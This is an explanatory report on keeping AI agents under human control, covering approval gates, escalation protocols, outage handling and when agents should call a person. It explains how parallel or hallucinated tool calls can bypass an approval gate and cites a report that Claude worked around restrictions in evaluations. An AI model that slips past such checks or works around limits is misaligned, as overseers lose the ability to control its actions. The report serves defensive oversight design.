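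The task seems to explain much of this. Khan also wrote five tasks that each required two changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and GPT-4o requested both in one turn in all 500 runs. Many ordinary jobs also require more than one change. In τ-bench's own solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks need at least two. A purchasing agent that has to order parts and tell the factory when they will arrive could send the message while the order is still waiting for approval.

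### Reports from users and replies from maintainers

Khan found 13 public reports of such failures from other people, covering LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern work that repeated on resuming, and two concern cancelled work that carried on. The other five concern several approvals pending at once, but none describes an unapproved action that took effect. There is strong evidence of that main failure from tests, but none yet from these reports. It would be easy to miss, since a manager who clicks "reject" has little reason to check whether the order went out anyway.

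Some of LangGraph's maintainers have acknowledged part of the problem. One of them filed a report that when a step has two approvals pending, answering one makes the whole step run again. The report was still open in July 2026 as an improvement request. By then the project had accepted a partial fix for steps with a single approval, and in January it had closed three related bugs together. Until the open report is resolved, developers should probably avoid putting two approvals in one step.

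Khan reported another LangGraph fault, in which a crash while the framework is saving its progress can make a finished step run again. The fault appears only on some machines. Several developers reproduced it, and maintainers and other contributors have proposed three fixes.

### What a workflow engine fixes

Temporal is a workflow engine, a program that keeps long jobs going through crashes and restarts. It records the result of every completed action in a history, and after a restart it reuses those results instead of repeating the actions.

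Khan tested Temporal by shutting down the program that ran a workflow while an approval was pending, then approving the request and starting a fresh copy. The earlier action had still happened only once. Temporal therefore avoids the repeated actions that LangGraph produces when it resumes. But Khan had switched off Temporal's automatic retries, so the test does not cover cases where an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost.

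Temporal does not fix the other failures. A parallel action went ahead while the workflow waited for approval, and an action that overran its deadline took effect after the timeout. A cancelled action also took effect unless it had been sending heartbeats, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in its reply to them. A developer can fix the last problem by adding heartbeats to every long-running tool. Khan does not count these results as broken promises, because Temporal's documentation says a tool must cooperate with cancellation and never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

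Khan recommends an engine of this kind for new systems. Moving an existing agent to one means rewriting the code that controls its steps, which many companies will not want to do.

### A gate outside the framework

When an approval request shares a round with other actions, the software has three options. It can make all the actions wait, which loses the speed of running them in parallel. It can let the others run without waiting, as the frameworks do now. Or it can require each action to get permission from a checkpoint outside the round just before running. A framework could include this checkpoint, but a company that uses several frameworks would then depend on each of them to build and maintain it.

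Khan built the checkpoint as a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool changes anything, it sends the gate a request with the name of the run, an idempotency key and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gate applies four rules:

1. It holds an action that needs approval until a person decides.
2. It keeps refusing a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
3. It allows each action once and refuses repeats.
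4. After a cancellation it refuses everything else from that run, including requests from tools that are still working.

In the machine example, the gate would hold the $45,000 order for tools only if the company had marked it as needing approval. The gate holds single actions, not whole runs, so it would release an unmarked order at once, whatever the manager was still considering. The company still has to decide which actions are dangerous.

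With the gate in place, no action ran before the decision in any of the 1,200 live runs. The gate also stopped every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. It needs about 20 lines of Python around the tools and no change to the framework.

The gate itself adds little delay. Khan ran 20 τ-bench shop tasks with the gate and 20 without. The gate approved all 20 changes that the agent submitted without waiting for a person. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per change, in tasks that took 30 to 40 seconds. Waiting for a person will usually take far longer. When the gate also saves each decision to disk before it answers, the typical delay rises to between 7 and 11 milliseconds.

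The third rule has a drawback, which is that the gate records only that it allowed an action. If an agent receives permission and crashes before it sends the order, the gate will refuse the second attempt as a repeat and the order will never go out. Li's proof about lost requests makes a choice between risking a missing order and risking a double one unavoidable, and for a $60,000 order a missing purchase is probably better. But somebody should compare the gate's list of permissions with the suppliers' confirmations, or the company may not discover that parts are missing until the factory needs them.

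The gate also cannot recall an action it has already released. If it allows a payment just before someone cancels the run, the payment may still arrive. Actions with several stages need particular care. Many card payments begin with an authorisation, which reserves the customer's money, and end with a capture, which collects it. If a manager approves the authorisation but rejects the capture, the money stays reserved until someone releases it.

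### Tools that bypass the gate

The method works only if every action passes through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool can act without being checked. Khan considers finding all such tools in a large program much more work than writing the 20 lines of code.

Some bypasses are hard to foresee. In one set of 1,000 runs, Llama 3.3 invented tool names in 117. If a framework passes unknown names to a general-purpose program that tries to carry them out, the model can get around the gate. The framework should refuse such requests or send them through the gate like any others.

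The operating system can enforce the condition more strictly. Khan confined the tools so that the gate was the only network address they could reach. A forgotten tool then fails visibly the first time anyone uses it, instead of silently placing orders. Changes to files and shared memory need separate restrictions, which Khan also tested. These confined tools cannot contact suppliers either, so a company would need another program to send approved orders.

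Strict enforcement seems worth the effort because agents do not always accept a refusal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts the unintended actions it found into four categories, and in two of them Claude had worked around a restriction or limit.

### When the gate itself is down

The agents cannot work without the gate, a shared service, so it creates the same problem as the ledger. Khan's answer is to fail closed. In the tests, the tool did nothing when the gate had never started or when Khan killed the gate mid-session. After a restart, the gate accepted new actions but still refused to repeat one it had allowed before the crash.

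While the gate is down, no agent that uses it can take any guarded action. Khan considers this justified because the gate protects against actions nobody can undo. That argument is convincing for large payments, but less so for actions that reduce a risk, such as withdrawing an order. A company could exempt a short list of these from the gate, as AuthGuard-R does for robots, or make sure that a person can take them without the agent.

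The gate can rebuild its memory from a log on disk. If a crash has damaged only the last entry, the gate skips it, because no tool can have received an answer based on it. If an earlier entry is damaged, the gate does not start until an operator has repaired the log, because that entry might record a cancellation. The gate does not save requests that are still waiting for a decision, so after a crash the manager's list of pending approvals is empty until the agents resubmit their requests. An agent that crashed at the same time may never do so. The agents' own queue of orders should therefore record which ones are awaiting approval.

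Running several copies of the gate shortens an outage. Khan ran three, killed the lead copy, and saw another take over within 1.9 seconds without losing the record of what the first had allowed. This was an easy case because all three ran on one machine. With a simulated 10-millisecond round trip between copies, a typical request took 21.5 milliseconds, much less than the seconds a model needs to choose its next action.

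The CAP theorem still applies with three copies. Two of them must agree before the gate allows anything, so an agent that can reach only one copy during a network split has to wait.

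## A draft internet protocol for pausing an agent and reaching a person

Khan's gate holds an order until a person decides, but the company still has to settle who that person is and what happens if nobody replies. Sato (2026) proposes rules for both in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*. Under these rules, software pauses the agent and contacts the people on a list one after another. If none of them decides, the software does what the company chose beforehand.

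The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and this one has no formal standing. Its only named author is Tom Sato, whose Japanese company MyAuberge has a hospitality booking system. Sato has replaced the June 2026 version, number 04, with version 07, which is dated 5 September and expires on 5 March 2027. Version 07 keeps the June version's basic rules for pausing an agent and for each person's time limit. Additions since June include prompts to people who have not replied and a temporary block on people who approve requests too hastily.

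The text is still rough. Version 05 lost several core sections, including all the rules on time limits, and Sato restored them in version 06. The draft also expands GEC, the abbreviation for its central component, in two different ways. For now it is more useful as a source of detailed design ideas than as a standard to adopt.

### One escalation from start to finish

The GEC, or controller, is a program that stands between an agent and everything the agent can change. Neither the agent nor the application around it may bypass the controller. For each state change, the agent submits a request that includes its goal, its confidence and its proposed action.

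Sato defines ten triggers for an escalation. Company policy may require a person's approval for an action, the agent may report that it is unsure, or a monitored value may cross a preset limit. Other triggers include a budget running out, a cancelled mission, conflicting laws in two countries, and evidence of a crime in the data the agent is reading. For budgets and evidence of harm, the controller has to rely on facts it can observe, even if the agent reports high confidence, because a badly calibrated or manipulated model may not report any uncertainty, according to Sato's June version.

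Suppose agent A wants to order 400 sensors for $18,000, and company policy sends every order above $10,000 to a person. The controller pauses A's session and refuses every state change, including those that policy would normally allow. A may still read the order's state, the log and the status of the escalation, and list the actions open to it, so it can keep planning. Because the controller checks each state change separately, it would stop a parallel branch of A's session from sending an order during the pause, a failure that occurred in the frameworks Khan tested.

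The controller then sends a signed request to the purchasing manager, who is first on the list. The manager can choose from up to six decisions.

| Decision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Approve | The action runs if company policy also permits it |
| Approve with constraints | The same, with added conditions such as a time window |
| Redirect | The agent takes a different action, which the person names |
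| Terminate | The session ends and the agent loses its authorisation |
| Defer | The person gets more time and the pause continues |
| Approve with payment | The person adds to the budget (only for budget triggers) |

An approval does not override company policy. If the manager approves the sensors but policy forbids buying from that supplier, the order does not go out. Sato argues that whether an action is sensible and whether it is permitted are separate questions for separate authorities. This protects the company from a hurried manager, but it also stops a manager from using an approval to get around a faulty policy during an emergency.

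The list has no general option to refuse. Sato allows a simple refusal when the controller requests clarification or confirmation before an action, but has not settled whether to make it a general decision. In an escalation like this one, a manager who dislikes the order has to redirect the agent or end its session. To end the session, the manager must write a safety reason, or the controller rejects the decision. The controller does not check the quality of the reason, so one word would be enough, but it is odd to require a written reason for a stop command.

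### Sixteen minutes, or thirty-one

Each person on the list gets at least 60 seconds to decide. When that time runs out, the controller has to notify the next person within 30 seconds. Each person may also extend their time once per escalation, by no more than the original limit.

Suppose the list contains the purchasing manager, the finance manager and the duty engineer, each with a limit of 300 seconds. The controller sends its request at 2 pm. These are the latest times at which each step can happen:

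| Step | Nobody replies | Everyone takes a full extension |
|---|---|---|
| Controller notifies the purchasing manager | 2:00:00 | 2:00:00 |
| Purchasing manager's time runs out | 2:05:00 | 2:10:00 |
| Controller notifies the finance manager | 2:05:30 | 2:10:30 |
| Finance manager's time runs out | 2:10:30 | 2:20:30 |
| Controller notifies the duty engineer | 2:11:00 | 2:21:00 |
| Duty engineer's time runs out | 2:16:00 | 2:31:00 |

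If nobody replies, the total is

3 × 300 + 2 × 30 = 960 seconds, or 16 minutes.

If everyone takes a full extension, it is

3 × 600 + 2 × 30 = 1,860 seconds, or 31 minutes.

In the 31-minute case, the controller has reached all three people and none of them has decided. This is a different problem from failing to reach anyone, and perhaps arises because nobody on the list knows enough about the order or feels entitled to approve it. The pause can also last longer than 31 minutes, because a monitoring condition that fires during it can add an amount of time the company set in advance.

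Raising a person's time limit may not give them much longer to reply. By default, the controller sends a prompt after five minutes of silence. It may send at most three prompts, and if the third goes unanswered, it must treat the person's time as used up. Someone with a one-hour limit who never replies would get only 15 to 20 minutes, depending on how long the controller waits after the last prompt, which Sato does not specify. A company that wants to allow the full hour also has to lengthen the interval between prompts.

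### When nobody answers

When one person's time runs out, the controller can do one of four things:

- Contact the next person, which is the default while anyone remains on the list.
- Suspend the order until somebody deals with it through a separate recovery process.
- End the session and revoke the agent's authorisation.
- Approve the action automatically.

The company has to make this choice in advance, and the controller is not allowed to make it when the time runs out. That seems right, because nobody is available then to weigh the risks, and an agent with an unfinished job is a poor judge of whether silence means consent. Choosing in advance also lets the controller check the settings before any agent starts work. The controller must refuse to load settings that combine automatic approval with an action the company has marked as high-value.

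Sato also forbids automatic approval when an action has gone to a person because company policy required it, so the $18,000 order could never be approved just because nobody replied. In medicine, aviation and nuclear operations, a person must approve each action and give a written reason. Where automatic approval is allowed, the controller still has to check company policy, and it suspends the order if policy forbids the action.

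Automatic approval has few uses within these limits. Sato suggests it for monitoring conditions that only notify people, but in the June version such a condition does not pause the agent, so there is nothing to approve. It would have an effect if an agent declared itself unsure about a low-value action and nobody replied. The agent would then take the action it had asked for help with, possibly after one person had been silent for 60 seconds. Most companies would lose little by leaving this option off.

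Once everyone on the list has failed to respond in time, the controller may only suspend the order or end the session. Sato recommends suspension for most cases and makes it the default if the company hasn't chosen an option. The draft doesn't argue for this at length, but the reasons are fairly clear. Suspension lets nothing through and keeps the agent's work and authorisation, so a person can resume the job later. Ending the session revokes the authorisation and also closes the mission if no other session is working on it.

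Suspension is unsafe for some tasks, such as when a robot is holding a load or a trader relies on a stop-loss. If a company ends the session instead, Sato requires it to have already defined what happens to the object in each state it could be in. A company could use those definitions to set a safe state for each task.

Resuming after a suspension is the weakest part of the design. Suppose the finance manager sees the request at 2:20 and wants to approve it. Sato describes a suspended session as still paused, but also requires the controller to reject any decision that arrives after the list has run out. The manager therefore has to use the recovery process, which the draft does not describe. The draft also does not require the controller to send reminders, so if the supplier's last truck leaves at 5 pm, the order could stay suspended from 2:16 until the truck has gone. A company using this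 design should write the recovery process itself, name the person who runs it, and keep calling people while the order is still useful.

### What would happen in an outage

None of the ten triggers is the loss of a shared service. The closest is the preset monitoring condition. In the June version, Sato allows such a condition to trigger when an object enters a certain state, a number crosses a limit, or a pattern appears in the log. It can either block the agents or only notify people. The company could run a small program that records how many seconds have passed since the ledger last replied, and set a condition that blocks state changes when the number exceeds 30.

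This arrangement could detect an outage late. The controller checks monitoring conditions after each new entry in its log. A ledger that stops responding creates no entries, so the controller might not check the condition until an agent next tried to act. To avoid this delay, the small program would have to keep writing to the log throughout the outage, and the log would have to be on a system that was still working.

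The controller also handles each object separately. If a second trigger fires for an order that is already waiting, the controller adds it to the existing request instead of sending a duplicate. But fifty different orders could still produce fifty requests at once, as when Waymo's cars overloaded their remote staff in the San Francisco blackout. Registering the whole budget as one object might let a single request cover every order.

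Another rule could temporarily block a quick reviewer's approvals. Sato wants to catch people who approve requests without reading them, so the controller gives each person a readiness score between 0 and 1. Response speed counts for 25% of the score, variety of decisions for 20%, written reasons for 20%, time on duty for 20% and signs of stress for 15%. If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the controller stops accepting that person's approvals, by default for 30 minutes.

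Suppose the purchasing manager has just come on duty, is calm, and approves ten identical small orders in under three seconds each without writing any reasons. The scores for speed, variety and reasons are all zero, and the other two are at their maximum:

0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35.

The controller would block the manager's approvals for half an hour in the middle of the outage, although the manager could still end sessions. Sato makes an exception when more than 40% of the requests came from one agent session within 15 minutes, because that suggests an attack. In an outage the requests would come from many sessions, so the exception probably wouldn't apply. The rule is reasonable for large orders, since three seconds is too short to read one. For small identical orders, it would be better to ask the manager once about the whole batch.

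The available decisions also fit an outage poorly. If the ledger will be down until 5 pm, the manager can't tell the controller to wait until then, because with a 300-second limit an extension can last at most five minutes. Approving the order lets the agent act while the ledger still can't record the purchase. The best choice is probably to redirect the agent to queue the order, which works only if the company has already defined queueing as an action. Amazon's database was unreachable for 157 minutes in October 2025, about five times as long as the 31-minute case.

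Sato lets the company choose the message channel, with options including phone notifications, messaging apps and email. If the channel reports that it could not deliver a request, the controller immediately tries the next person. This is sensible when one phone number is wrong, but if the whole messaging service is down, all three attempts might fail within seconds. The draft does not specify whether the controller then suspends the order immediately or waits for the time limits to expire. If the channel reports nothing, each person's time limit starts when the controller attempts delivery, so 16 minutes could pass without anyone seeing a message. The people on the list should therefore be reachable through different services, including at least one ordinary phone line.

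The controller may also fail. Agents that depend on it would then be unable to change anything, as with Khan's gate, and nobody would receive a call, because the controller makes the calls. Sato does not require a backup controller or explain what happens to running time limits after a restart. An alarm on a separate system would cover the worst case, in which every agent has stopped and no person knows.

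A stop command also needs a working network. When a person ends a session, the controller revokes the agent's authorisation and must notify every system that relies on it. A supplier's system that is cut off from the network could keep accepting the old authorisation. Short leases would limit how long it could do so.

### Restoring autonomy slowly

In Sato's design, an approved session returns to normal operation immediately. Zagarella (2026) proposes a more cautious return in *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions*, another individual Internet-Draft, dated 24 August 2026, on how much checking an agent needs before it acts. For actions with outside effects, Zagarella describes three degrees of oversight: the agent acts alone, it prepares a draft that a person confirms, or it stays blocked until a person authorises the action.

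A single failed check immediately moves the agent one level towards more oversight. To move one level back, its success rate must stay above a threshold for a set number of evaluation rounds. If the company sets that number at five, two failures would take agent A from acting alone to blocked, and A would need ten good rounds to return. Zagarella reasons that missing a dangerous failure is usually far worse than some unnecessary checking. The same caution would have helped the telescope at Ganyu, which returns to its main model after one successful call.

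The two drafts could work together. Sato's controller would contact a person about one order, and Zagarella's rule would determine how many of the following orders also need a person. But Zagarella does not give values for the thresholds or the number of rounds, and is unclear about when oversight increases. One rule increases it after a single failure, while another increases it only when the success rate falls below a lower threshold. An agent that failed one check in 20 would get more oversight under the first rule, but not under the second if the threshold were 90%.

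A shared outage would cause a larger problem because if the ledger fails, every agent's checks may fail with it. All the agents would then need human approval when people are busiest, and would still need it after the repair until they had built up enough successes. It would be reasonable to restore autonomy faster when the ledger caused the failures than when the agent made mistakes.

### Agents that belong to several organisations

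Everything so far assumes that one company runs all the agents and the controller. Sato lists systems run by several companies as an open problem. The draft does not fully specify how a pause would spread when one company's agent has passed work to another's. It also leaves open whether the second company must respect the first company's decision that an action needs human review, and how it could verify that a person had approved the action.

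*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful framework for this case, distinguishing three arrangements by how much governance the agents share. Australia's industry department commissioned the study from the Gradient Institute, and the Australian AI Safety Institute released it in August 2026 as its first publication. The last column of the table below adds what each arrangement implies for stopping an agent.

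| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who can stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | It can stop all of them |
| Several organisations share an environment | A joint agreement or a mediating party | Each can stop its own; stopping others depends on the agreement |
| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority | Each can stop its own and refuse to deal with the rest |

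Suppose a company's agent, A, orders parts from a supplier's agent, and the company then pauses A. The supplier's agent may still accept the order, book a truck and charge for the parts. The company can ask the supplier to stop its agent but can't force the supplier to do so. A contract between them should state who may request a stop, how quickly the other side must act, what happens to orders already in progress, and who pays if the request is a false alarm. Without such a contract, the company's main protection is to limit what A can commit to.

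A company may not notice that it has moved from one arrangement to another. Reid and colleagues warn that when a human supplier starts using an agent to answer, the company's system includes an agent that the company does not control. By contrast, if a vendor runs a purchasing agent for the company, Reid and colleagues count that agent as the company's own. The company should still make sure it can stop the agent at night without waiting for the vendor's support desk.

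Reid and colleagues are also sceptical of relying on escalation at all, because agents can spread a failure faster than people can intervene and can send more requests than people can handle. Sato's design partly addresses this, because the paused agent can do no further harm through the controller while it waits. But the pause does not apply to other companies' agents, and a long queue of requests still exhausts the people who have to answer. Automatic limits such as exposure caps should handle most cases, so that people receive only the requests that need judgement.

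### Whether the draft meets the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including faults in their surroundings. It lists backup systems and fail-safe plans as options but does not require any particular one.

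The Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied both articles to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 moves that date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that buys factory parts is probably not high-risk, so neither article would bind it, though both describe sensible precautions.

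Sato presents the mechanism as the "technical specification for human oversight required by EU AI Act Article 14", but later withdraws much of this claim by declining to promise that a system built to the draft would satisfy any regulation. The later position is correct, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised European standards, and an individual Internet-Draft is not one of them.

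The draft covers part of what Article 14 requires. The pause holds an action until a person has considered it, the request explains the proposed action, and the person can end the session. The rule against hasty approvals also addresses a risk named in the Act, that people may rely too much on a system's output.

The main gap is the lack of a stop button. In Sato's design, the controller starts every escalation and accepts a decision only while one is open. If the duty engineer notices agent A behaving strangely and nothing has triggered a pause, the engineer has no direct way to end the session. Suspending A's whole mission in the separate service that tracks missions would trigger a pause, but that is a roundabout way to stop one agent. Sato allows extra triggers, so a company could define one that lets a named person start an escalation at any time.

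Sato also leaves open what the people on the list must do and how to tell genuine oversight from oversight in name only. A company could list three people who know nothing about purchasing and still follow every timing rule, but that would hardly count as effective oversight under Article 14. Sato also wrongly places automatic logging under Article 14 instead of Article 12, and cites a point 14(3)(d) that does not exist.

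The draft makes no claim about Article 15, which matters more in an outage. A company with a high-risk system would need its own plan for a failed controller, a dead message channel or a missing ledger, and would have to test that plan separately from the approval process.

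## How long to wait before calling a person

Sato's draft limits how long each person may take to answer, but a company still has to decide how long its agents should wait before calling anyone. Agents that call as soon as the ledger stops responding will wake people for faults that end within a minute. If they wait for hours, the factory may run out of parts before a manager who could have phoned the supplier learns of the problem.

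### Three clocks

Suppose agent A last heard from the ledger at 2 pm on Thursday. Three time limits run from that moment:

- The detection timeout sets when A treats the ledger as down, stops sending orders and starts to queue them. With a timeout of about 30 seconds, that is 2:00:30.
- The escalation limit sets when the software calls a person, for example at 2:30.
- The abandonment limit sets when the software drops the work it has been holding, or stops the agents altogether. For sensors that have to leave the warehouse that evening, it might be 5 pm.

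The detection timeout depends on how often a healthy ledger is slow, the escalation limit on the downsides of waiting and of calling someone, and the abandonment limit on how long the work stays useful. If the company used 30 seconds for both detection and escalation, the manager would get a phone alert for every brief network fault. With 30 minutes for both, A would order from an old balance for half an hour.

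Exchanges that cancel a disconnected trader's orders deliberately combine detection with abandonment, but few purchases are that urgent.

All three clocks should start at the last successful contact. If each one started only when the previous one ran out, the delays would add up to a total wait that nobody chose.

### The break-even rule

Suppose waiting costs $2 a minute in idle factory time. Calling the manager costs $60 but ends the wait, because the manager can buy the parts by phone. Nobody knows how long the outage will last.

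Mathematicians know this as the ski-rental problem. A skier who doesn't know how many days the season will last can rent skis each day or buy a pair. A good rule is to rent until the rent paid equals the purchase price, and then buy. For the agents, that means waiting

$60 ÷ $2 = 30 minutes.

The table compares this rule with the choice of someone who knew the length of the outage in advance.

| Length of outage | Cost with a call after 30 minutes | Lowest possible cost |
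|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $20 | $20 |
| 29 minutes | $58 | $58 |
| 31 minutes | $120 | $60 |
| 10 hours | $120 | $60 |

The company never pays more than twice the lowest possible cost, and no other fixed waiting time guarantees this. Calling after 20 or 45 minutes, for example, can cost two and a half times the minimum. If the agents call after 20 minutes and the ledger recovers a moment later, the company pays $100 when it could have paid $40. If they call after 45 minutes in a long outage, the company pays $150 when it could have paid $60.

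*Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* (Karlin, Manasse and colleagues, 1990) studies the same choice for a program waiting for something another program has locked. The program can keep checking, which wastes processor time, or give up the processor and spend a fixed amount of time restarting later. The paper proves that choosing the waiting time at random lowers the bound from 2 to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, and that no rule can do better without more information.

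For the agents, the random waiting time lies between 0 and 30 minutes, and later times are more likely. Its probability density is

*p*(*t*) = e<sup>*t*/30</sup> / (30(e − 1)),

which gives an average wait of 17.5 minutes. In a long outage the company then pays about $35 for waiting and $60 for the call. That is $95 on average, or 1.58 times the lowest possible $60. In a ten-minute outage it pays about $32 on average instead of $20, because the agents sometimes call unnecessarily.

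The bound of 1.58 applies to the average over many random draws. If the agents draw a wait of one minute and the ledger recovers just after they call, the company pays $62 instead of $2. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) looks for rules that limit such unlucky results. Randomising protects against an opponent who knows the rule and makes every outage last 31 minutes, but the length of an ordinary outage does not depend on the company's deadline. A fixed time is also easier for staff to understand, so it seems the better choice here.

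### When a long outage is likely to last longer

The break-even rule uses no information about outages. A company that knows how long they usually last can do better by asking, at each moment, whether one more minute of waiting is worth its price. That minute costs $2. If the ledger recovers during it, the company saves the $60 call. The agents should therefore keep waiting while

chance of recovery in the next minute × $60 > $2,

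which means while that chance is above one in 30, or about 3.3%.

Everything depends on how the chance changes as the outage goes on. In a Pareto distribution, which describes many quantities with a few extremely large values, it falls steadily. Suppose every outage lasts at least a minute, and the chance that one lasts longer than *t* minutes is

(1/*t*)<sup>1.2</sup>.

About one outage in 16 then lasts more than ten minutes, and one in 250 lasts more than 100. The recovery rate after *t* minutes is 1.2/*t* per minute, so it is 12% at ten minutes and 1.2% at 100. The agents should call when

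(1.2/*t*) × $60 = $2, so *t* = 36 minutes.

For any Pareto distribution, the best time to wait before calling a person is the exponent multiplied by the break-even time, which here is 1.2 × 30 = 36 minutes. The average cost changes little if the wait is slightly shorter or longer.

| When the agents call | Average cost per outage |
|---|---|
| At once | $60.00 |
| After 10 minutes | $9.48 |
| After 30 minutes | $7.95 |
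| After 36 minutes | $7.93 |
| After 2 hours | $8.35 |
| Never | $12.00 |

The 30-minute rule costs only two cents more than the best one. Waiting two hours looks nearly as good on average, but in a long outage the company would pay $300 instead of $132. Avoiding a few calls would hardly justify that risk.

If the recovery rate stays constant, agents should either call a person at once or never call, so a time limit doesn't help. Suppose outages last 20 minutes on average and the chance of recovery is always 5% a minute. However long the agents have already waited, one more minute is worth 0.05 × $60 = $3 and costs $2, so they should never call. If outages last 40 minutes on average, the minute is worth only $1.50, so they should call at once.

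A rule of never calling a person would be reckless in practice, because a very long outage suggests that the assumed recovery rate is wrong. Suppose 90% of outages are simple faults that last five minutes on average, and 10% are serious ones that last five hours on average. Each type has a constant recovery rate, but the agents can't tell which type they face. After 20 minutes most simple faults have ended, so there is about an 85% chance that this one is serious. The overall chance of recovery has fallen to about one in 30 per minute, and the agents should call.

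### How long real outages last

Internet connections show this pattern of slowing recovery. *End-To-End WAN Service Availability* (Dahlin, Chandra and colleagues, 2003) found that a Pareto distribution with no finite mean fitted connection failures of more than 30 seconds well. Such a distribution has an exponent of 1 or less, so with the costs above, the agents should wait at most 30 minutes. The measurements are more than 20 years old, though, and gaps between them left the exact lengths of the failures uncertain.

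The durations of power cuts also have a long tail. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Typical models of the distribution system restoration process*, used records from four American utilities to measure the time between the first repair and the last when several outages overlap. The longest of these times follow Pareto tails with exponents of 1.58 to 1.90, but those tails begin only after 280 to 429 minutes. With an exponent of 1.6, the chance of recovery in the next minute is about 0.5% after 300 minutes. If waiting cost $2 a minute, waiting another minute would be worthwhile only if a call cost more than $375.

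*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) found that the median recovery time for web and cloud services had not improved in 20 years, but the 95th percentile had become four to ten times shorter.

Hochstein (2025) argues in *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* that the mean duration of incidents has no predictive power. Hochstein plotted 591 incidents from 2025 at the internet company Cloudflare. Most were short, but the longest lasted about 18 days. These durations come from Cloudflare's status page and may differ from what customers experienced.

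Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains why customers experience longer outages than a company's records suggest. The company counts each outage once, but a long one affects more customers. Suppose outage lengths follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for such data, with half of outages ending within 30 minutes and one in 100 lasting more than ten hours. The average outage then lasts a little over an hour. Brooker puts the average recovery time that customers experience at about six hours, but that is the full length of the outages they encounter. Brooker's own formula, which counts only the time remaining when a customer arrives, gives about three hours.

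Under the recovery-rate rule, the agents in Brooker's example should call a person at once, because the chance of recovery peaks at about 2.7% a minute and never reaches the necessary 3.3%. In the Pareto example, they should wait 36 minutes, but only because half of those outages end in less than two minutes. A company whose typical outage lasts half an hour should not copy the 36-minute limit.

AI services may be closer to Brooker's example. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) lists 104 outages of OpenAI's API up to August 2024, totaling 7,891 minutes, or an average of 76 minutes each. Anthropic's API had 25 outages, averaging 67 minutes.

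Outages have remained common since. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interface was available about 99.05% of the time over 90 days, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, lists 838 hours of disruption relevant to developers at Anthropic between January 2025 and October 2026, and 887 hours at OpenAI. The Anthropic total is about 5% of the period, compared with about 1% in Uptime Institute's figure, probably in part because AIDA also covers Anthropic's developer website and coding tool.

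A company can use its own outage records without choosing a probability distribution. Suppose 40 past outages lasted at least 20 minutes, and ten of those ended in the next ten minutes. The recovery rate was then about 2.5% a minute, which is too low to justify more waiting, so the agents should call a person by the 20th minute. The company could also test every possible deadline on its past outages and choose the one with the lowest total cost. Karlin and colleagues proved that, with enough records, the average cost of using this deadline is at most 1.58 times the lowest possible, provided future outages follow the same pattern as past ones.

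### When the person takes time to respond

So far we have assumed that the harm from waiting ends as soon as the agents call. Suppose instead that the manager needs ten minutes to reach a computer and start work. If every minute of waiting does the same harm, the agents should call slightly later, not ten minutes earlier.

The reason is that the call no longer helps with an outage that ends within those ten minutes. Delaying the call by a minute still saves $60 if the ledger recovers during that minute. But it adds $2 of waiting only if the outage is still going on when the manager would have started work. With a response time of *R* minutes, the agents should wait while

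chance of recovery in the next minute × $60 > $2 × chance that the outage lasts at least *R* more minutes.

In the Pareto example, a ten-minute response time moves the best moment to call from 36 minutes to about 46.

The break-even rule shifts in the same direction. Someone who knew that the outage would be long would call at once and pay for ten minutes of waiting plus the call, or $80. If the agents call after *T* minutes, one bad case is that the ledger recovers just afterwards, which multiplies the lowest possible cost by (*T* + 30)/*T*. The other is that it stays down, which multiplies it by (*T* + 40)/40. The two are equal when

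*T* = √(30 × 40) ≈ 35 minutes.

When there is a deadline, the agents should call early enough for a person to act before it. Suppose missing the last truck at 5 pm would stop the factory, and a person needs 20 minutes to arrange the purchase. With three people on Sato's list, up to 16 minutes can pass before the last of them answers. The agents must call by 4:24, or earlier if the 30-minute limit runs out first. If the ledger fails at 3 pm, they call at 3:30. If it fails at 4:10, they call at 4:24 instead of 4:40, and if it fails at 4:30, they call at once.

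For such deadlines, the company should plan for a slow response instead of an average one. If the agents allowed only three minutes for a reply, a manager who usually answers in three minutes but takes 40 minutes one time in ten would miss one truck in ten.

### Limits on money and queues

When many agents lose the same ledger, they should share one escalation limit. Suppose 50 agents each lose $2 a minute and one manager can deal with the whole outage. If each agent calls after its own 30 minutes, the company pays $3,000 for waiting and $3,000 for calls, and the manager's phone rings 50 times. Together the agents lose $100 a minute, so the break-even time is

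$60 ÷ $100 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds.

That is barely longer than the detection timeout, so the agents should make one call almost as soon as they are sure the ledger is down. If each agent's problem needs separate attention, as with Waymo's cars in San Francisco, one call is not enough, and the number of staff limits how many problems can be handled at once.

The cost of waiting can also change during an outage. The break-even argument still works if the agents add up the cost so far and call a person when it reaches $60. If each waiting order costs ten cents a minute, the agents call when the orders' waiting times add up to 600 minutes.

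| Orders arriving | Time until the call | Orders waiting by then |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a minute | 17 minutes | 69 |
| 1 a minute | 35 minutes | 35 |
| One order in total, at night | 10 hours | 1 |

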